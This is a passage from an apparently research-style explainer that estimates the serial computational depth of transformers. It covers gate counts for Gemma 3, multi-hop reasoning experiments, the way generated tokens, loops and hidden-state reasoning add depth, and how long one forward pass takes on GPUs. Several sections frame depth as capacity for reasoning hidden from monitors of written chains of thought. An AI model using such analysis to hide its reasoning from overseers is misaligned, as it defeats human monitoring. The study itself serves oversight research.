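The hand count for Gemma 3 27B is 2.2 times Redwood's figure. For Gemma 3 1B, which Sheffield and colleagues also worked through in detail, the ratio is slightly higher, at 4,490 to 1,954. The two teams agree on the number of layers, but they differ in what a gate may do and in how hard they tried to find a shallow circuit.

One of Redwood's gates can perform several operations. For a unit that multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the products and applies a ReLU, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count three gates in a row. Redwood counts one, because training has already fixed the weights and the result depends only on the two inputs. Gemma also stores many of its numbers in 16 bits, so two of them fit into one 32-bit value. A gate can then add four numbers in the first round instead of two, which removes a level from the addition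 tree.

The larger saving comes from normalisations. A normalisation multiplies the whole list by the same factor. Multiplying a list by a matrix and then rescaling gives the same answer as rescaling first, so the chip can compute the factor and the matrix multiplication at the same time and apply the factor later. Sheffield and colleagues use this to bring a layer of Gemma 3 1B down from 169 gates to 73. Of the 96 gates they save, seven come from the six matrix multiplications and 89 from the normalisations and other operations between the multiplications.

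This rearrangement does not require Redwood's more powerful gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth as a minimum over circuits, so the rearrangement would be valid under their rules too, and would probably bring their figure of 4,490 below 3,000. Most of the factor of two therefore arises because their bound follows the code in order, while Redwood tried to tighten its bound. Neither team has shown that its figure is the true minimum.

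A gate count is thus meaningful only alongside its method. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a looser comparison of this kind, saying that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Comparisons with neurons also depend on the method. By the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a simple neuron with 10,000 synapses is 16 gates deep and an average layer of Gemma 3 27B is 188, or about a dozen neurons in a row. Dividing Redwood's 86 gates per layer by 16 would give about five neurons, but that would mix two kinds of gate.

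### Long chains of trivial operations

Much of the gate depth in some models comes from operations that contribute almost nothing to their reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model with 61 layers, runs a procedure called Sinkhorn-Knopp twice in each layer, which repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers until its rows and columns add up correctly. Each run is about 100 gates deep, so the procedure adds 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200 gates of depth to one pass. Redwood's formula gives a total depth of only about 5,400 for an ordinary transformer with 61 layers, a width of 8,192 and a million tokens of text.

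Each run takes in just 16 numbers and contains no trained weights, so a line of reasoning could hardly be hidden in it. Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition and report that without these runs the deepest remaining path is 25% shorter. Subtracting 12,200 gates from a total of at most 17,000 would shorten the path by much more than that, so if both figures are right, another long chain must run alongside the rescaling.

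One remedy would be to allow larger gates. Sixteen 32-bit numbers take up 512 bits, so a gate with two 256-bit inputs could do a whole run of Sinkhorn-Knopp in one step, reducing the 12,200 gates to 122. But such a gate could also absorb trained parts of the network that have few inputs, so the count would miss real computation. To prevent this, Sheffield and colleagues would have to stop treating the weights as part of the gate. They also suggest weighting each path by the amount of arithmetic along it, but have not worked out how.

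Kimi-K3, another open model, is harder to classify. Some of its layers replace ordinary attention with a running summary of the tokens. In practice the chip updates this summary one token at a time, like the running total of 1,024 numbers described earlier. The mathematical form of the updates also allows a tree-like circuit to combine them, so the minimum depth grows much more slowly than the number of tokens. Its gate depth is still well above that of an ordinary transformer with as many layers. Sheffield and colleagues think this extra depth gives the model somewhat more room for hidden reasoning, but probably less than the same depth added by stacking layers.

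### Available depth

Even a tight bound would describe what an architecture allows rather than what a trained model does. The program by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses only the architecture, so it returns 14,856 for Gemma 3 27B whether the weights are trained or random. It would return the same number if every weight were zero, even though the output would then be the same for every input and a circuit of depth zero could produce it.

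The additions at the end of stages 5 and 7 are another reason for caution. Because each block adds its result to the token's list instead of replacing it, information can travel from the bottom of the model to the top without passing through any attention or feedforward block. In Gemma 3 27B, this shortest route through the layers consists of 124 additions, while the longest has more than 11,000 gates by the hand count. In a trained model, most of the information that matters for an answer may travel along routes much closer in length to the shortest than to the longest. Only experiments on trained models can measure how many dependent steps of reasoning they carry out.

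## How many reasoning steps fit in one forward pass

To complete the sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a person first recalls that Stevie Wonder sang the song and then recalls his mother's name. The second step depends on the first. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) used sentences like this to test whether a language model can take both steps in one forward pass, before it writes anything.

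Effective depth is the number of dependent reasoning steps that experiments show a model carrying out in one forward pass. Each step counted here is a lookup that uses the result of the previous one to find a fact or a link. For current models the number is about three, although a pass runs through dozens of layers.

### Why most layers add no step

Signals can bypass a transformer's blocks, so a model may not depend on any one layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers skipped a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. This did little harm except in the first and last few layers. Swapping layers 30 and 31 would break the computation if layer 31 needed something that only layer 30 computes, so neighbouring layers must often work independently.

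Many layers also refine a prediction that the model has already formed. Researchers can see this with the logit lens, which converts a token's unfinished list of numbers into word probabilities partway through the pass. In Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, Csordás and colleagues found that these predictions start to resemble the final one about halfway through the layers. The later layers mostly adjust the probabilities.

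A third cause is where training stores each fact. For example, if layers 10 to 20 can supply the name of Stevie Wonder's mother but the model recognizes him as the singer only at layer 25, it cannot use those layers to find her name, because a pass cannot return to earlier layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that support this explanation. When researchers copied a token's numbers from a later layer into an earlier one and let the pass continue from there, the models answered more multi-fact questions correctly.

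Larger models may still have this problem. Yang and colleagues found that larger models were better at recalling the linking fact, here the singer, but no better at using it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which the lower layers retrieved the linking fact correctly but the higher layers often failed to use it. A looped transformer could do better because it gets another chance at the second lookup.

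### Skipping and removing layers

Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B depends on the layers below it. They ran ten grade-school maths problems through the model and recorded what every layer contributed. Then they ran the problems again with one layer skipped and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' work much more than skipping one in the second half did. The late layers still mattered as much as the early ones for the next token, but their contributions were mostly independent of one another, so they added little to the chain of sequential steps. They also had almost no effect on the tokens after that, which suggests that they weren't computing intermediate results for later use.

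If models solved problems step by step through their layers, harder problems should depend on later layers. The team tested this with questions that chain different numbers of facts and with maths problems of different difficulty, using 20 examples at each level. For each level, they calculated the average position of the influential layers, weighted by influence. The average did not rise with the number of facts or the difficulty.

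They also compared two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48, by training linear functions to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model matched one halfway through the large model. This suggests that the extra layers divide the same computation into smaller steps.

Removing layers gives more mixed results. According to Csordás and colleagues, Gromov and others deleted half of a model's layers with little effect on a broad test of knowledge but a larger effect on maths. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that the middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning, and that the results depend heavily on the task, the model and the measure.

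These findings are compatible because a layer can be essential without being part of a long sequence of dependent steps. Adding 1,024 numbers in a tree takes 1,023 additions, and leaving out any one of them gives the wrong total, but the longest sequence of dependent additions is only ten. Deleting layers shows how much of its computation a model needs, while skipping layers and measuring how later layers change better shows which parts depend on each other.

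Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put a number on the layers that do new work. They use "effective depth" for this number of layers, which is different from the number of reasoning steps. Their results for three versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, which they list as having 64 layers, depend on where they draw the line:

| Sign that new work has mostly ended | Layer | Share of the stack |
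|---|---|---|
| Layers start to reinforce existing features instead of erasing them | 42 to 46 | 67% to 73% |
| The gap between the early prediction and the final one falls to half its maximum | 55 to 60 | 88% to 95% |
| The five likeliest words begin to overlap with the final five | 58 to 61 | 92% to 97% |

The share of layers used was fairly stable from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion one. Models used no more of their layers for contest mathematics than for everyday language, and those trained to write long chains of reasoning used no larger a share. Hu and colleagues describe their prediction-based measures as somewhat unstable, and by the half-gap measure, new work in one small model ended at layer 1. Even by the lowest estimate, the 32-billion model has more than 40 working layers, far more than the number of steps that models complete in tests of reasoning.

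### Questions that chain facts

Those tests use questions that a model can answer only by combining facts. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) gave them to 15 open models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with written reasoning switched off. One question, which requires two facts, is what year the director of *Jaws* was born. The team built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and used a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact.

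Detkov and colleagues describe three of the models they tested in detail, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. When these models had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37% to 64% of two-fact questions correctly, but none got above 12% on questions with four or more facts. *Omanic* (2026) reports a similar gap on another set of multi-fact questions. Even after answering the question for every component fact correctly, models got only about 60% of the combined questions right when they answered directly.

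The same three models did much better when the prompt contained the facts. The team invented names for every person and place so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. Each model correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of three-fact questions. Kimi scored 81% on four facts, 58% on five and 29% on six. DeepSeek did no better than chance on five facts, and Nemotron no better than chance on six.

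Much of this difference probably comes from where the facts are stored. Attention in any layer can read a fact from the prompt, so the model can find one link and then look up the next a few layers later in the same pass. But a memorized fact is available only in the layers that store it.

Kimi's scores also suggest that one forward pass has room for only a limited number of reasoning steps. Kimi kept 82% of its accuracy when the chain grew from three facts to four, 72% from four to five, and 50% from five to six. If each added fact had the same chance of causing an error, these percentages would be equal.

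Models follow chains more easily than networks with many branches. In another test, the team listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points, with about three links per point, and asked for a point exactly two links from a given start. The three models could name a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. By a rough calculation, a random choice would be right about 14% of the time. The two-link question requires a model to follow several links at once and exclude the direct neighbours, so the failure is partly due to limits on how much a model can keep track of in one pass.

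### Shortcuts

A correct answer to a two-fact question is weak evidence that a model took two reasoning steps. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could find the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. It could also get the right answer without the year by connecting an American actress with her own country.

Shortcuts may explain why older, smaller models seem to do better on some tests. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, correctly answered 59% of two-fact questions and 41% of four-fact questions when it had answered all the component facts correctly. The four-fact score is more than three times the best score of the much larger models in ImplicitHop on four facts from memory. Detkov and colleagues had removed chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't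 next to each other. This probably accounts for some of the difference, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

Liu and colleagues also examined the order of the steps inside the model. They copied a token's activations from each layer into a separate prompt and checked which names the model then produced. If the model worked through a chain, the linking facts should become readable in earlier layers than the answer. This happened for two-fact questions, but for four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first linking fact at layer 5.6.

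They conclude that the early layers recall many associated facts at once and the later layers select among them. If so, a model can answer a four-fact question in fewer than four dependent steps. The evidence is limited because a name can be readable in a layer without affecting the answer, and because the two averages are close.

Testing models on invented facts avoids this problem, because the models have no association between them before the experiment. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o on such facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The successes are strong evidence that the models took two real steps, since they could not have memorized the combination. The failures fit the storage explanation,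 but they could also result from how the models learned the invented facts.

### Finding a path

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a task with no facts to recall and no obvious shortcuts. The prompt lists the links of a star-shaped network, in which several branches of equal length leave a central point. The model is given the end of one branch and has to name the first point after the center on that branch, in one forward pass. The branches look alike, so the model can only find the answer by tracing the links between those two points.

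The team calls a branch of seven points a seven-step problem. Tracing back from the seventh point to the first takes six lookups, so the number of lookups is always one less than their number of steps:

| Model | Longest branch solved better than chance | Lookups in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers, trained from scratch | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, trained further on the task | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, without examples | 5 | 4 |
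| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 | 6 |

These limits are generous, because a model passed if it beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin, however small, for at least one of the branch counts tested. Progress also appears slow in the table. Without examples or extra training, GPT-5.4 managed only one step more than GPT-4o, although the versions tested were released 19 months apart, in August 2024 and March 2026.

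Much of the limit seems to come from training. The models learned only from whether their final answer was right, so they had to discover the whole method before getting any useful signal. Models trained on six-step problems from the start never beat chance, but models that first learned on shorter branches beat chance at up to eight steps, or seven lookups. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and others, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems solved at least 15 steps in one pass almost perfectly. Transformers can therefore do many more reasoning steps in one pass than the large models do.

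A long path can sometimes be followed in a short chain of steps, however. Suppose every point on a branch simultaneously finds the point before it. In the next round, each point can combine two of these results to find the point two places back, and in later rounds the points four and then eight places back. Four rounds are enough to cover a distance of seven, and a transformer could run them because it processes all the tokens of a prompt together.

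The evidence suggests that models mostly trace the branch one point at a time instead. In the small transformer, attention concentrated on the links between the end of the branch and the centre. When larger models failed on branches longer than those they had learned on, they often named the wrong point on the correct branch. These mistakes made up 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors. A model that traced back from the end and ran out of layers would make the same mistake.

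### The time horizon without written reasoning

Researchers also measure what a model can do in one pass by how long the same problems take people. A model's time horizon without written reasoning is the human working time of problems it solves 50% of the time when it has to answer at once. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, measured this for maths problems in late 2025. Redwood Research cites a later paper, *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026), that estimates such horizons for leading models.

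A time horizon measures how useful a model is without written reasoning, but it can't be converted directly into a number of steps. A hypothetical model might have a horizon of three minutes. At the 2 to 12 mental operations a second estimated earlier for chains of reasoning, a person could complete 360 to 2,160 operations in that time. A 62-layer transformer can't perform that many dependent steps in one pass, even if every layer performs one.

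Such a model would have to reach the answer differently from a person. It might recall a formula that the person had to derive, or try several cases at once where the person tries them in turn. In long multiplication, for example, a person works out the partial products one by one, although none depends on another. A model could therefore have a horizon of several minutes with an effective depth of three.

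### An estimate

The best single estimate of effective depth is about three lookups per forward pass, with a range of two to seven. The figure depends on what the model has to look up and on how reliable the answer has to be:

| Task | Lookups in a row | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory | 2 | 37% to 64% |
| Facts in the prompt | 3 | 94% or more |
| Facts in the prompt, Kimi | 5 | 58% |
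| Tracing a branch, GPT-5.4 with examples | 6 | Better than chance |
| Tracing a branch, models trained on shorter branches | 7 | Better than chance |

Working in parallel would not reduce the central figure of three, because following three links takes three rounds whether a model traces them one by one or doubles the distance covered each round. It could reduce the upper end from seven to four. Shortcuts could lower the figure for facts recalled from memory, but they are unlikely when the facts are in the prompt, because those prompts use invented names and decoys.

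A model with 62 layers, like Gemma 3 27B, would therefore complete one lookup about every 20 layers, with a range of 9 to 31. Some of those layers do necessary work within a lookup, such as identifying which fact the question needs. But the layer count still overstates the length of a model's reasoning by a factor of roughly ten to thirty, and the gate count from Brown-Cohen and colleagues overstates it by a factor of thousands.

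The estimate applies to companies' current training methods. The 15-step result shows that training on problems of gradually increasing length can produce much longer chains, at least on a narrow task. Looped models could also exceed the range, and GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly loops part of its layers, may already do so.

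## How generating tokens adds serial depth

A transformer that can chain about three lookups in one forward pass can chain many more by writing down intermediate results. For example, if asked what year the director of *Jaws* was born, it can write "Steven Spielberg" and look up his birth year in a later pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a generated answer as one large circuit made of copies of the same network. The first copy reads the prompt, and each later copy reads the prompt plus the tokens from all the copies before it. The longest path climbs through every layer of the first copy, leaves as a token, enters the bottom layer of the second copy and climbs again. The total serial depth is therefore about

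layers × generated tokens.

Gemma 3 27B processes a prompt of any length in 62 layer-steps, but it needs 62,000 to generate 1,000 tokens. Those 62,000 layer-steps amount to about 11.5 million gates in a row, based on the hand count of the model's gates.

### The link between passes

A token carries little information from one pass to the next. A token from a vocabulary of V entries carries at most log₂ V bits, which is 17.2 bits for the 151,936 entries of the mixture-of-experts model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues tested. A predictable token carries much less. Gemma 3 1B internally represents each token as 1,152 numbers of 16 bits, or 18,432 bits. Its vocabulary has 262,144 entries, so each token it writes carries at most 18 bits, about a thousandth as much.

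Later passes can also read the KV cache, which stores the states of earlier tokens, but each layer's attention reads only the states from the layer below. If Gemma 3 27B works out a result at layer 50, later passes can use the stored result only from layer 51 onwards, which leaves 12 layers. If the model writes the result as a token, the next pass can apply all 62 layers to it. A chain longer than 62 layer-steps therefore has to go through at least one written token.

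Each token carries little information, so a model needs many passes to write out one large intermediate result. The order of a shuffled deck of cards, for example, contains 226 bits. A model that needs to start a new pass from that order must first write at least 14 tokens, and probably several times as many, and each token takes a full pass.

### What written steps make possible

Circuit complexity is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them. It groups problems into classes according to how fast the circuits may grow with the input length n:

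| Class | Circuits allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed depth and polynomially many gates, where an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs | Checking whether any bit is 1 |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus majority gates, which test whether most of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying or sorting numbers |
| NC¹ | Depth proportional to log n and polynomially many gates, each with at most two inputs | Combining a long list of rearrangements |
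| P/poly | Polynomially many gates and any depth | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰, and most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though this is unproven. A single gate in the first two classes can combine thousands of inputs, so depth in these classes doesn't count the trees of additions that make up much of a transformer's gate depth.

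Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do with and without written steps. If its numerical precision is also fixed, it can solve only problems in AC⁰ in one pass, so on long enough inputs it cannot tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. If the precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length, the limit rises to TC⁰.

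With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In the proof, the model writes the output of one gate per token. The numbers that mark each position in the text also specify the next gate and its two inputs. Attention fetches the inputs, and the feedforward block combines them to compute the gate's output.

Suppose a model evaluates the circuit "B and not A" with A = 0 and B = 1. It first writes 1, the value of "not A". It then fetches that 1 together with B and writes the answer, which is also 1. Because every written value enters the next pass at the bottom layer, the circuit can be arbitrarily deep.

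The proof uses one token for every gate, whether or not the gates depend on each other. For example, a model that added 1,024 numbers in a tree, one addition per token, would write 1,023 tokens even though the tree is only ten additions deep. The theorem therefore guarantees that T tokens are enough to compute T gates, but those gates may contain far fewer than T dependent steps.

In theory, very short chains add almost nothing. Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens and then writes ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a shallow circuit can try them all at once and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it. With 1,000 written tokens there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible chains, which is too many to try. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly concludes that, for an input of n tokens, a chain proportional to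 log n adds little power and one proportional to n adds much more.

Beyond that length, more steps keep helping. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that some problems are solvable in about n^1.01 written steps but not in any number proportional to n. For longer chains too, raising the exponent by any amount makes more problems solvable. The proof relies on an earlier result that links the number of tokens to ordinary computing time. A transformer can imitate T steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, in a number of tokens proportional to T. A Turing machine needs roughly T² steps to imitate a transformer generating T tokens, because every pass looks back at all the earlier tokens.

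The number of tokens a problem needs also depends on how much one pass can do. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites proofs that parity, multiplication and finding a median require reasoning chains proportional in length to the input. Those proofs apply to transformers whose attention can use only one earlier token at a time. All three problems are in TC⁰, so the proofs do not apply to ordinary attention, which can average over many tokens.

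All these theorems fix the number of layers and let the input grow without limit, so they are less informative about a 62-layer model working on a 50-step problem. They also show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), many studies have found that accuracy falls sharply as problems get longer, even when the models have intermediate steps to work from.

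### Experiments on serial tasks

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on tasks that seem to need many steps. In one task, permutation composition, the input lists a series of rearrangements of five objects, and the model must give the result of applying them all. Models that didn't write out the partial results were usually about 20% accurate, the same as guessing one of the five objects. Models that did could solve the task.

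In iterated squaring, the input gives a starting number, a prime below 1,000 and a number of squarings. After each squaring, the model takes the remainder from dividing by the prime. Starting from 3 with the prime 11, the chain runs 3, 9, 4, 5, 3. Models struggled to learn this without writing out the chain, but a single layer was enough when they did.

The improvement came largely from feeding the intermediate values back into the model, rather than from the extra training examples that a written chain provides. The team tested this by training other models to predict the same values without reading them back. These models did better than models trained only on the answers, but much worse than models that wrote the chain, especially when they had few layers.

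Even so, the length of these chains is a poor measure of how many steps the tasks require. Rearrangements can be combined in pairs, like the numbers in the addition tree, so a list of 1,000 takes only ten rounds. Iterated squaring has no known shortcut for carefully chosen moduli, and some cryptography depends on that. But with a small prime modulus, the powers of a number soon repeat, so a few dozen multiplications can replace 1,000 squarings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not meet the technical conditions for hardness. Their third serial task, working out the output of a random circuit, is a type of problem that probably has no shallow method in general, and writing the chain helped there too.

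In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer transformers to combine lists of 8 to 128 elements. The elements came from several sets, including one of 60 rearrangements of five objects. Models that wrote the running result after every element solved the task at every length. When the team erased this chain of results and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to chance, which is 1 in 60 for that set. Models trained to write fewer results than there were elements did not solve the task. One pass could in principle combine several elements, so this failure probably reflects what the models learned as well as what they could compute.

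The team also tried this on open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy on two sets of competition math problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain did. When the models kept only the start of the chain, their accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

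These results show that the models needed their chains, but not how many of the steps depended on earlier ones. A model that loses a chain containing the answer would do badly even if a shallow method could have found that answer. Nobody knows the best accuracy that a shallow circuit could reach on these mathematics problems. For long lists drawn from the set of 60 rearrangements, a shallow circuit can do no better than chance, provided that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

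### When tokens outnumber dependent steps

Padding is the simplest example of generated tokens that don't increase a computation's minimum serial depth. A model can read a prompt followed by 1,000 dots in one pass, because all the dots exist in advance. If the model generates the dots itself, it runs 1,000 passes in a row, but the same computation could run in one pass because every dot is known beforehand.

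Dots can still help a little. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that an idealized transformer of fixed depth, given enough blank tokens, can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. The blank tokens provide more places to store intermediate values, which makes the computation wider but not deeper. He et al. proved a matching limit, showing that a model does no better than the best shallow circuit when its chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as a restatement of the question.

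Real chains mix new results with other material. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) divides their length into three parts: the depth of the computation, the number of choices the model has to make in order because each affects the next, and overhead such as summarizing, backtracking and working out the same result again. Notation also adds length. Li and colleagues wrote each rearrangement as a list of five numbers, so one dependent step took at least five tokens, while He and colleagues used one token for each rearrangement.

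**Speculative decoding** produces several tokens for each pass of the large model. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model then processes them all in one pass, as it would part of a prompt, which gives its prediction at every position. The large model accepts the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own choice and discards the rest. If it accepts them all, it adds one more. Done correctly, this gives the same distribution of text as the large model would produce alone.

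Suppose that the small model drafts four tokens at a time and that the large model accepts each with a probability of 80%, provided it accepted those before. The average number of tokens per round is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36.

Writing 1,000 tokens then takes about 298 passes of the large model instead of 1,000. If the large model has 62 layers and the small one has 12, each round is a chain of 4 × 12 + 62 = 110 layer-steps, or 33 per token. The text finishes sooner, but multiplying the number of tokens by 62 would overstate the serial depth by almost a factor of two.

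**Text diffusion** separates the number of tokens from the number of sequential steps more completely. A diffusion model starts with a masked or random draft and revises the whole draft at every pass. If it produces 1,000 tokens in 20 passes over one second, it completes 20 dependent passes per second. An ordinary model that writes 50 tokens per second, one per pass, completes 50. The diffusion model writes 20 times as fast but has only 40% as much serial depth per second, assuming both models have the same number of layers.

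However, more information can move between its passes. Each pass gives the next a full draft of 1,000 tokens, which can hold 17,200 bits at 17.2 bits per token. Redwood Research distinguishes models that pass on only tokens, such as LLaDA, from those that also pass on hidden numbers, such as Google's DiffusionGemma, and so can carry even more.

Sending more information from each pass to the next does not fully make up for using fewer passes. He and colleagues proved that when a model beats the best shallow circuit on a task, no fixed number of passes can generate the model's chain of thought, even approximately. This limit applies to a diffusion model that always uses 20 passes. A diffusion model that writes text in blocks, finishing each before starting the next, can avoid the limit because the number of passes grows with the length of the text.

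Running reasoning branches in parallel produces more tokens without lengthening the chain. Suppose a system runs eight copies of a model on one problem, each writing 1,000 tokens, and then a final copy reads them all and writes a 200-token answer. The system has written 8,200 tokens, but its longest chain is 1,200 forward passes. If the branches have different lengths, the longest determines the depth. The same is true of agents that send each other messages, except that when a branch waits for a message, the chain that produced the message also counts toward that branch's depth.

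### Depth without tokens

Looped layers add depth inside each pass. If a 62-layer model runs all its layers four times before producing each token, 1,000 tokens take 248,000 layer-steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with enough padding and a number of loops proportional to log n, where n is the input length, a transformer can tell whether two points in a graph are connected, which a fixed-depth transformer probably cannot do. For an input of 1,000 items, log₂ n is only about ten, so loops can sometimes replace a written chain of reasoning that is a hundred times longer.

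Models that reason in hidden states repeat the whole pass without writing tokens. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds its final hidden state back into the first layer instead of turning it into a token. Redwood Research calculates that 1,000 such steps would make the hidden computation 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. A count of visible tokens would miss all of these steps. For a model as wide as Gemma 3 1B, each step could pass on 18,432 bits instead of the 18 bits in a token.

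Other designs write tokens but change what the tokens represent. Redwood Research describes models with extra vocabulary entries that correspond to no human word, and models that blend several possible tokens into one input. In both cases each token still takes one pass, so the number of dependent steps is the same as for ordinary text.

Recurrent networks, which pass a running state from token to token, add less serial depth than hidden-state reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a recurrent network's state can move up a layer or along to the next token, but cannot return to the bottom layer. The longest path is therefore about the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With 62 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 1,062 steps, compared with 62,000 when a hidden state returns to the first layer after every pass.

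Looped models can accidentally gain a similar path back to earlier computation if they share cache space between loops. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but saves memory by storing states for only five. Loop 6 overwrites the states from loop 1, loop 7 overwrites those from loop 2, and so on. When the next token runs loop 1, its attention reads a state that the previous token reached after five loops. The next token then runs five loops of its own, and the token after it reads the result.

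The chain grows by five loops with every token, so after 1,000 tokens it is about 5,000 loops long, even though no token goes through more than ten. None of this chain passes through the written text. In such a model, even filler dots could extend the hidden computation.

### A rule for counting

To find the number of dependent steps in a generated answer:

1. Include every forward pass that contributed to the answer, even if it produced no visible token.
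2. Find the longest chain in which each pass needed a result from the one before, and ignore anything that ran alongside it.
3. Add up the layers along that chain, counting a layer again each time a loop repeats it. The result is the number of layer-steps.
4. To count reasoning steps instead, count only the results along the chain that a later result depends on.

Applied to the examples above, with 62 layers in each main model, the first three parts of the rule give:

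| Method | Tokens written | Passes in the longest chain | Layer-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per pass | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62,000 |
| Speculative decoding | 1,000 | 298 large, 1,192 small | 33,000 |
| Text diffusion in 20 passes | 1,000 | 20 | 1,240 |
| Eight branches and a final answer | 8,200 | 1,200 | 74,400 |
| Four loops per token | 1,000 | 1,000 | 248,000 |
| 1,000 hidden steps, then a written answer | 200 | 1,200 | 74,400 |

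The fourth part requires reading the text. Suppose 400 of an answer's 1,000 tokens restate the question or format the reply, and the other 600 state 40 results at 15 tokens each. If ten of those results are separate checks that nothing else uses, the longest possible chain of written results has 30 steps. The model may also take steps it doesn't write down. At three lookups per pass, the 1,000 passes allow at most 3,000 steps, so the count is between 30 and 3,000. Replacing parts of the chain with filler, as He and colleagues did with whole chains, can help narrow that range. If the model still answers correctly without a passage, and doesn't work out the same results again later, the answer did not depend on that passage's steps.

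## How long one forward pass takes

Gemma 3 27B goes through 62 layer-steps in every forward pass, so the number of layer-steps it completes each second depends on how long a pass takes. On graphics chips, a pass of a large model usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few tens of milliseconds, which is millions of times longer than a clock cycle. The arithmetic for a single token takes very little of that time. The chips spend most of it fetching weights from memory, starting operations and waiting for results from one another.

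### From a clock cycle to a matrix multiplication

A clock cycle on Nvidia's A100 chip lasts about 0.7 nanoseconds. Before the chip can multiply two numbers, it has to move them to its arithmetic units, usually through small, fast memories called caches. Reading the L1 cache, the one closest to the arithmetic units, takes about 30 cycles, and reading the larger L2 cache takes 200 to 350. Starting a new operation adds more delay. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an A100 therefore needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication.

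| Event on an A100 | Time | Clock cycles at 1.41 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle | 0.7 ns | 1 |
| Reading the L1 cache | 21 ns | 30 |
| Reading the L2 cache | 140 to 250 ns | 200 to 350 |
| The smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 µs | 6,300 |
| A matrix multiplication near the chip's top arithmetic speed | 100 µs | 141,000 |
| 200 of those in a row | 20 ms | 28 million |

The time in the fifth row is much longer than in the fourth because a chip comes close to its top arithmetic speed only on large jobs, where fixed delays make up a small share of the total time.

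### Reading the weights

A dense model, one without alternative experts, uses every weight in every pass. The weights of a large model don't fit in the caches, so a graphics chip keeps them in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. An H100, the successor to the A100, can read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second from this memory.

*How fast can an LLM go?* works through an example with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on two H100s, with each weight stored in one byte. In this setup, reading the weights and one conversation's KV cache takes 10.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.035 milliseconds. If the chips served only one conversation, their arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

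Providers fill that idle time by batching:

| | 1 conversation | 64 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights and KV caches | 10.4 ms | 12.75 ms |
| Arithmetic | 0.035 ms | 2.2 ms |
| Tokens per second in each conversation | 96 | 78 |
| Tokens per second in total | 96 | 5,018 |

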